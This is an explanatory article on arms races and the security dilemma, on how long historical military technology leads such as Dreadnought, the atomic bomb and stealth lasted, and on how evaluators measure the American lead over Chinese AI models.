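# The race between defenders and adversaries in military technology, and whether a lead in military AI can be kept

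## What does it mean to describe military technology as a race?

Military technology is the equipment and software that armed forces fight with, and the knowledge of how to make and use it. States compete over it in peace and war. When one state gains a better weapon or sensor, its rivals try to copy, buy or steal it, or they look for a countermeasure, which is a device, tactic or program that cancels the advantage. For example, a rival may use a jammer to cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The first state then has to find a way to counter the jammer, and the cycle continues. Soldiers, officials and journalists commonly call this a race.

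Over the past decade, people have also applied the word "race" to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be almost inevitable. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre observed that "AI arms race" had become a catchphrase among both supporters and critics of military AI. He thought the phrase misleading, partly because AI is a technology with many military and civilian uses, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon.

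### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, lists computers, lasers, sensors and navigation equipment among the dual-use goods that exporters need permission to sell abroad. For example, a film crew can buy a small quadcopter drone to shoot a wedding, and an infantry unit can buy the same model to look for enemy trenches or drop grenades into them. Governments can more easily guard purely military technology, according to Montgomery (2020) in *Double or Nothing?*, because they can classify it and it has few other uses. Civilian firms now develop much of the technology that armed forces want and store it digitally, so it spreads easily.

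The term also covers technology that serves both attack and defence, such as a program that finds flaws in software. The advantage from such a program often depends on who finds a flaw first, whereas with the drone it depends on who buys it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an AI model that found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it, but an attacker who had found it before them could have used it to knock out firewalls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about flaw-finding tools in general.

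### Three kinds of race

"Race" can mean a contest to reach a goal first. The usual example is the space race, which had an obvious end when Americans stood on the Moon. The White House invoked it in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such finish line. They describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of capabilities, in which a leader could "win" for good only by using its advantage to disable the other side permanently.

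The most likely candidate for a finish line is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Some writers expect that whoever builds it first could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that this possibility alone could set off an intense arms race. A lead of a few months in AI could become decisive only if such a finish line exists.

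In an arms build-up, by contrast, two states each keep adding to their forces because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914 and the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Scholars usually define it by spending. Scharre uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent. The growth must also come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes.

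Scharre found that military AI did not meet that test. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now old, and Scharre left out private investment because most of it does not go into weapons. That exclusion is harder to defend for a dual-use technology. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, and the Pentagon intends to draw on what such companies build. The question of whether rivals can agree to limits belongs with this kind of race, because each state arms in reaction to its rival and may also react to its rival's restraint.

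Biologists use "arms race" in another sense, for the endless exchange of adaptation and counter-adaptation between species such as a predator and its prey. The prey gets better at hiding, the predator gets better at seeing, and after many generations neither has gained on the other. Military measures and countermeasures can work the same way. Neither side reaches a goal, and budgets need not grow. Scharre thinks this sense does fit one part of military AI, the pressure to automate decisions to act faster than an opponent who is automating too. Questions about this kind of exchange include how long a lead lasts, whether either side stays ahead in a long war, and whether AI helps those who protect computer systems more than those who break into them.

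How much a state risks by being cautious depends on the kind of race it is in. If only one side can take the prize, a six-month delay for testing or legal review might lose it. In an exchange that never ends, the same delay may lose the state one round. People who argue about whether ethical limits are too risky often disagree, without noticing, about which kind of race they are describing.

### Defenders, adversaries and the security dilemma

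"Defender" and "adversary" are names that each side gives itself and its rival. They describe a point of view and do not settle who is in the right. (In a single engagement the words have a narrower meaning: whoever protects a computer network or an airfield is defending it, even if their government started the war.)

Before the First World War, the British saw their own navy as protection for their shipping and Germany's new fleet as a threat. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". The Germans, however, knew that in any quarrel the British navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade.

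Jervis found an even neater case in a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson, who was considering whether Britain or Russia might build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so he concluded that on balance Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

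In a security dilemma, steps that a state takes for its own safety make its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Making a rival less secure can be useful, since it may deter an attack, but it does harm if the rival responds and both end up poorer or in more danger than before. Scharre considers the security dilemma a much better description of military AI than "arms race", because a security dilemma can exist without a surge in spending. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race helps create the dilemma by leading each country to read the other's investment as a threat.

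Not every conflict is a misunderstanding caused by the security dilemma. Jervis judged the British half right about the German fleet, which was indeed meant for use against them. He also described how British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite error of taking Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

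### The offence-defence balance

The severity of the dilemma depends on what scholars call the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a standard example in which a state must invest $3 million in its forces to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defence. The balance is then 3:1, and defence is cheaper than attack.

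Jervis explains that where defence is cheap, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, the rival can reply with less again, and the arms build-up dies down. As an invented example, suppose each side must spend 50 cents to offset every dollar the other spends. An increase of $100 million then draws replies of $50 million, $25 million, $12.5 million and so on, and the two states together never add more than $200 million. If each side must instead spend $1.50 to offset a dollar, the replies grow to $150 million, $225 million and more, until one state runs out of money or decides to stop.

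He distinguished this from the question of whether striking first with existing forces is an advantage. When it is, a crisis becomes more dangerous, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to attack first.

No single balance between attackers and defenders applies to all warfare. Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that the balance depends on the kind of conflict, the attacker's objective and the parties, and that it can shift simply because both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the half-wall.

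### Model lead, fielded lead and victory

When people say that one country is "ahead" in military AI, they may mean that its companies have better models. This model lead is the number of months before a rival has a model as capable as the leader's. In April 2026, Chan put the American lead over China at several months or more. A country may also have a fielded lead, which is the number of months before a rival's forces can use a capability that its own forces already use.

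Adopting a military technology means buying it, testing it, training people and reorganising units around it. Montgomery separates adoption from the spread of an invention because the obstacles are different. A military may get hold of a technology but lack the money, experts or supporting equipment to use it, or it may add the technology to an old organisation and gain very little. These obstacles can also protect a military that is ahead. Montgomery notes that by the time a rival has absorbed what it copied, the copy may be years out of date.

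Differences in how quickly countries field new models can also cancel a lead in developing them. If one country has a new model seven months before its rival but takes two years to get it to its troops, while the rival takes one, the rival's troops will have it after 19 months, five months before the leader's.

Fielding a technology first is also not the same as winning a war. Scharre recounts that Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly out of fear of what France was doing, and that the gas brought more suffering to soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage. Much also depends on the balance between offence and defence described above. Jervis observes that where defence is strong, small and weak states can hold off larger ones or make conquest too expensive to attempt.

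### The race in official language

The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its senior leaders in January 2026 that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Such a race has no finish line in view, so it is closer to the biologists' sense of the word than to the Moon landing, which the White House had held up as a model some months earlier. American officials call both a race, but a policy suited to reaching a fixed goal may not suit a contest without an end.

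China's official aims only partly overlap with the American ones. In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan prioritises the armed forces' shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. Jamestown's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* reports that the plan also calls for mechanisms to bring civilian technology into the military, but takes the reappearance of old policies as a sign that earlier reforms had limited success.

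Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AI that matches humans at all tasks, even if some Chinese companies talk about it, and that China is "running several different AI races", including in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, only one side is currently committed to reaching superintelligence first, while at least two are competing to put AI into their armed forces.

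The case for hurrying rests on two claims, that adversaries always catch up and that the answer is to move faster. One can accept either without the other. Arbel and Tokson believe that rivals catch up quickly in AI, so they doubt that speed helps, since a leader who races ahead shows everyone else what works. They concede that "always" is too strong, because leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. If rivals always catch up, moving faster only gains time, and the value of that time depends on what a military can do before they do.

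## How long have earlier military technology leads lasted?

A lead in military technology can end when rivals copy the technology, find a countermeasure, or turn to something cheaper that makes the original matter less. The best-known leads of the past 120 years lasted from a few months to about three decades. These leads are not a representative sample, and some of the dates depend on what counts as catching up.

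| Lead | Dates | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British all-big-gun battleship | 1906 to 1909–11 | 3 to 5 years | German imitation |
| British air-defence radar network | 1940 | About 9 months | Germany organised its own |
| British foil strips against German radar | July 1943 to early 1944 | About 6 months | German radar on another wavelength |
| US atomic monopoly | July 1945 to August 1949 | 4 years | Soviet research and spying |
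| US hydrogen bomb | November 1952 to August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | Soviet research |
| US stealth aircraft | 1980s to 2017 | About 30 years | Chinese imitation, still incomplete |
| US stealth combined with precision bombing | 1991 to the mid-2010s | Over 20 years | Chinese and Russian missiles and air defences |

### Imitation

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, carried only big guns, while other battleships carried guns of several sizes. It had the firepower of two or three older ships, and its turbines made it faster. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so wiped out part of Britain's existing lead.

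*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) estimates that Germany copied Britain's all-big-gun battleship within three to five years. Germany might have done so sooner, but its yards kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905, although its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903. The head of the navy, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, also obstructed German research on turbines. Even so, by 1910–11 German firms were making turbines as good as the British ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

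The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, had expected at least twenty, because he thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and the skilled people. But in September 1945 the Los Alamos scientists who had built the bomb stated that it had required no new scientific principles and that other countries could probably make one within a few years. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017), the US Air Force officer Mark Brow attributes much of the speed to Soviet spies, but judges that the Soviet Union would eventually have built a bomb without them.

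Brow dates the end of the American atomic advantage to 1949, because from then on an atomic attack might bring an atomic reply. The advantage lasted longer if one counts usable weapons, since in 1960 the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 354. A successful test shows that a rival knows how to make a weapon, but building an arsenal takes years more. Similarly, a lead in deployed military AI can outlast a lead in AI models.

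The nuclear monopoly gave the United States a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army, and Brow thinks it gave American leaders the confidence to stay in Europe. They did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Some senior officials proposed striking any country that tried to build one, but the Truman administration rejected the idea.

Brow counts a lead of only nine months for the hydrogen bomb, from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet one of August 1953. But the Soviet device had a different and much weaker design, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the American type until November 1955.

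### Countermeasures

Germany had better radars than Britain in the 1930s, with shorter wavelengths and greater accuracy. But Britain had a more definite problem to solve: how to stop bombers from reaching London as they had in the First World War. It built a chain of fairly crude stations and connected them to a command system that told fighter squadrons when and where to meet a raid, so pilots did not have to patrol around the clock. Brow estimates that the resulting advantage lasted about nine months in 1940. After that, Allied bombing gave the Germans a reason to organise their own radars for defence.

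German air defences lost much of their value on the night of 24 July 1943, when British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of aluminium-coated paper strips. Each strip was about half as long as the wavelength of the main German fire-control radar, so it reflected the signal strongly, and false echoes filled the screens. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, far fewer than usual. Both sides had known of the technique for more than a year, but neither had used it for fear that the other would copy it. Within weeks, the Germans were sending up fighters whose pilots searched for bombers by eye over the burning cities. By early 1944, many German night fighters carried a new radar with a longer wavelength, on which those strips had little effect.

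Stealth also began as a countermeasure. In the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Egypt and Syria used the SA-6, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that Israel lacked the equipment to counter. American planners concluded that an aircraft that relies on jamming known radars is always vulnerable to an unfamiliar one, so they spent more on making aircraft hard to detect.

Most designers had thought it hopeless to try to hide an aircraft from radar. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the distance by only 16 percent. To cut the distance to a tenth, designers must make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. In the mid-1970s, engineers at Lockheed found that flat, angled panels could reduce the cross-section enough. They drew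 on a Soviet physicist's published work, which American intelligence had translated in 1971. The US government then kept the programme's existence secret. Alan Brown, one of the designers, said the secrecy was partly meant to "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

In the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117 stealth aircraft armed with precision-guided bombs flew 2 percent of the attack sorties but hit nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, credits America's technical advantage with giving it decisive superiority over regional powers for more than two decades. Serbia shot down an F-117 in 1999, but China and Russia did more to erode the lead by building air defences and long-range missiles to keep American forces at a distance. In 2014 the Pentagon started the "third offset", a programme to find technologies that would restore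 its advantage.

### Cheaper substitutes

The end of a lead is harder to date when a rival finds a substitute, because the original technology keeps working. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than the United States did. President Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead of trying to match them, and cut the budget for ground forces. The Soviet advantage in troops remained, but it mattered less until the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown enough to make the American threat doubtful.

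The anti-ship missile is a more recent example. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) told the two researchers that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion. At $1 million each, China could buy 13,000 missiles for the price of the carrier, though it would also need satellites, aircraft and radars to find a moving ship.

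Mauro Gilli agreed that systems for defeating a weapon are often much cheaper than the weapon. But he argued that because China also builds carriers, fighters and attack submarines, it either doubts that its missiles are enough or is wasting money. He allowed that China might want these ships and aircraft for more ambitious aims. In that case, its missiles could still make American carriers much less useful near China, even though it would need its own carriers to do the same jobs elsewhere. There is a similar question about whether cheap drones make tanks much less useful.

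### Has imitation become harder?

Andrea Gilli, of the NATO Defense College, and Mauro Gilli, of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, think that cases like *Dreadnought* are a poor guide to the present. They argue that copying was easy before the First World War but has become much harder since, because weapons have become so complex. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that a latecomer has an advantage, because it saves the cost of research and avoids the leader's mistakes. The Gillis ask why any state would then pay to innovate, if it could simply wait and copy.

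A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. The number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts, because any part may interfere with others. As a rough illustration, 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The tolerances are also very fine. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment.

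One result is that a country needs far more before it can use a stolen design. The Gillis call this absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools, skilled workers and past experience that turn a blueprint into a weapon. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within about a year. Modern weapons often need equipment that no civilian firm has. The Soviet Union learned from the spy John Walker's ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. (In the early 1980s the Soviets got round this by buying machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export rules. A rival can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks.)

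The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. The United States struggled to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had retired or left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. Tacit knowledge also belongs more to organisations than to individuals. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a rival that hired or kidnapped one of them would learn only a small part of how to build it.

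The Gillis tested this by comparing Germany's imitation of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They chose a case where copying should have been easy. China's economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures in China. In three intrusions between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of the F-117 from Serbia.

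China nevertheless took about twenty years to develop its own stealth fighter, the J-20, which entered service in 2017. The Americans had needed about as long for the F-22, so China saved little or no time. The Gillis also judged the J-20 inferior because features at its sides and rear made it easier to detect, its flight-control software had problems, and its engines were too weak. China had spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

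They also say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. That is still small for a country that had access to so much of the design, and some of it may reflect lower costs in China rather than copying.

They also mention Japan in passing, which makes a cleaner comparison because the country is the same in both periods. In 1905 the Japanese navy had mostly British-made warships, and by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a world leader in high technology and had decades of American help, but the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much to produce.

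### Objections

The scholar Robert Farley objected to the choice of cases in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He wrote that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain built one, whereas stealth required new research. Farley thought a better modern parallel would be precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing parts, and which China seems to have mastered more successfully than stealth. He added that the spread of cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons depends largely on whether states choose to build them.

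The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on several components that were themselves new, while the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. They were comparing two eras, and they think the growth in complexity between them matters more than differences in the type of innovation. This defends their claim about the long trend but does not help much in judging how long a particular lead will last, because China copied some weapons quickly and others slowly in the same decades. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it too describes advanced technology as difficult to copy.

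The thirty years in the table also overstate how hard stealth is to imitate, because for much of that time no capable rival was trying. Brow argues that the Soviet Union had the science and industry for stealth but chose to spend its money on air defence. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China did not start work on a stealth fighter until the late 1990s. China then took about twenty years to imitate the technology, and its J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. Both periods are still much longer than Germany needed before 1914.

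China has made a good deal of progress since the Gillis wrote. It now has about 500 J-20s, according to the open-source estimates in Balestrieri (2026), *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*. The United States built 187 F-22s, though American forces also have several hundred F-35s. China has also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier. In Li (2026), *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, the state newspaper Global Times presents the J-20 as a shift "from follower to leader".

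The upgraded J-20As that arrived for the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 had older WS-10 series engines, Newdick (2026) reports in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*. It is unclear how many J-20As have the more powerful WS-15. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, told Altman (2026) in *How China’s Stealth Technology Stacks Up* that the United States was probably still ahead in stealth, sensors and integration, though he had seen no intelligence since leaving office in January 2025.

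The Gillis therefore seem to have been right that quality would be slow to copy, but China has built stealth fighters in large numbers without first matching that quality. In The Diplomat, they argued that second place in stealth may be worth little, since a couple of badly tightened fasteners can make an aircraft visible to radar. Nobody has tested in combat whether that holds for a fleet of 500 somewhat inferior fighters.

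### Which features of a long lead does AI share?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected the length of a lead in military AI to depend on where the technology comes from. Technologies with commercial uses usually spread fast, because companies sell them abroad and competitors copy them for profit. In the nineteenth century, railways greatly helped armies move troops, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks soon covered much of the world and no country kept a lasting lead. Horowitz argued that if armed forces adapt commercial AI, a leader will have trouble staying ahead.

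But the most important military uses may have no civilian counterpart. His main example was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would have to steal such a system or develop their own, and whoever adopted it first might keep a large advantage.

Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about how typical stealth is. He calls it an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. They consider it typical of what modern weapons have become. *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019) extends their argument to AI, which they do not expect to let newcomers easily overtake the established arms producers. For AI models themselves, Horowitz's commercial scenario has so far been more accurate. Companies build the most capable models, and Chan estimated that the United States led China by a matter of months.

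Earlier military technology leads lasted longer when rivals needed scarce materials, tacit skill or complex integration to catch up, or when the leader kept the technology secret. Each of these factors applies to AI to a different degree.

AI's scarce material is computing power, which requires advanced chips. Horowitz observed that training a model takes a great deal of computing power and running the finished model takes much less. A shortage therefore hinders a rival that wants to train its own model more than a rival that has obtained a copy. The machines that print the most advanced chips are as hard to imitate as any jet engine. China has tried for more than a decade to acquire the technology from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen had assembled a prototype using parts from older ASML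 machines. Getting from a prototype to reliable production can take a long time, as it did with the J-20's engine.

Training a large model also takes tacit skill, but this skill spreads more easily than an engine maker's because researchers change employers and publish their methods, and companies release code. Google made its TensorFlow software public in 2015, and Horowitz expected such openness to speed the spread of AI.

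A company that sells AI models cannot easily keep its advances secret, because releasing a model shows every competitor that they are possible. The bombing of Hiroshima likewise revealed that an atomic bomb could be built, while Lockheed kept such knowledge about its own work secret. Armed forces can more easily hide how they use a model. Horowitz warns that states may then assume the worst about a rival, because they can watch it build an aircraft carrier but cannot easily measure its progress in AI.

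Military AI most resembles stealth in how hard it is to integrate. A drone swarm has to keep working after the enemy shoots down some of the drones. Its software must resist hacking and false signals to a degree few civilian products need, and the swarm must work with aircraft, satellites and warning systems that were never designed for it. The Gillis' argument applies better to such a system than to the model inside it, so a country could lose its lead in models within months and still be years ahead in what its forces can do. It could not count on staying ahead for decades, though, since Britain's lead in radar also came from integration and lasted about nine months.

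## How far ahead is the leader in AI, and how do rivals catch up?

Judging by what companies have made public, American firms have led in AI for the past few years, and Chinese firms have usually taken four to eight months to match them. Some rankings reported in 2026 made the gap look smaller, at 2 or 3 percent, and a few placed a Chinese model first.

### How researchers measure the gap

A single test covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would not work, because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes how it works. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a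 difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch then looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the scores that models have actually achieved.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, uses a similar method. It keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train their models on them. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it solves about 91 percent.

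Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published comparisons of AI models' hacking ability, which matters to armed forces and intelligence agencies. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One network takes 32 steps to conquer, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open weight models are those whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

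| Evaluator and ability | Model | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, general | Best open-weight models | Early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI, general | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AISI, hacking | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
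| scaling01, general | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| UK AISI, hacking | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | About 4 |

The gap may have shrunk during 2026. After Kimi K3 came out, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. But these figures come from different evaluators, and most of the figures cover a single model. UK AISI, which had measured six to ten months for most of 2025, found a shorter gap in July 2026. In December, UK AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

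### Why the rankings disagree

Kimi K3's results varied from test to test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied partly on Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers to the same request they prefer. Users preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second in the world at office work such as making spreadsheets and presentations.

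*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, measured how well models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The most quoted comparison of the two countries, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also uses Arena's ranking. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that in March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent although neither model had changed. The 39-point difference is more informative,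 because it means that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

That margin is narrow, but it only measures which answers people prefer. Both models can probably handle most of what people ask on such a site, so votes often depend on tone and layout. A ranking based on these votes may show almost no gap between two models even when only one of them can do a day's worth of difficult programming.

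Tests with right and wrong answers have a similar problem once the best models get nearly everything right. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9 percent. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than the older Opus 4.6.

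Rankings that average several tests depend on which tests their makers choose. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index in October. scaling01 objects that AI agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of that index, and that its scoring doesn't account for how hard each test is. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index in July. It was about five months behind on Epoch's index.

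Percentage estimates of the lead can also jump with a single release. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, an apparent drop of a third in one month.

### Looking back and looking forward

Most estimates that express the lead in months measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one. A military planner would rather know how long the follower will take to match the leader's current model, since that is how long today's advantage will last. The two figures can differ considerably. scaling01 found Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but expected Chinese companies to take 6.6 to 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, counting from Anthropic's announcement of it in April 2026.

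Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 show the same difference. The best open-weight models were four months behind, but they were also 8 points lower on the index. Epoch finds that the frontier, meaning the best score at any given time, rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace a follower needs about seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure is shorter probably because the leaders had made an unusually large jump shortly before.

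Rivals may catch up with Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. In hacking, at least, Moonshot took only about four months to match Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures compare models that outsiders have been able to test, not those that either side holds in secret. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing them was uncertain, and that China had caught up less than it seemed.

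Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and so may the armed forces and intelligence agencies of both countries. The published gap is between released products, so the gap between the best models each government could use in a war might be longer or shorter.

### Can anyone hoard the ideas?

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argued in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that a country cannot keep a lead in AI by making the discoveries. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for almost a century, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because governments can keep others from getting the enriched uranium and precision equipment a bomb requires. AI ideas, he writes, cross borders within weeks or months in a form that others can use directly. The chips are commercial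 goods sold around the world in growing numbers. He concludes that the advantage goes to whoever fields the ideas fastest.

Published research is the most open of these channels. One laboratory describes a method, others test it, and a rival builds it into its next model without paying for the failed attempts. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Laboratories also published the methods for training models on human feedback and for getting them to reason in steps. Dotterrer counts nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined techniques from Western research in its R1 model of January 2025 and came close to the best American systems with far fewer chips. Other Chinese companies built on R1 within months.

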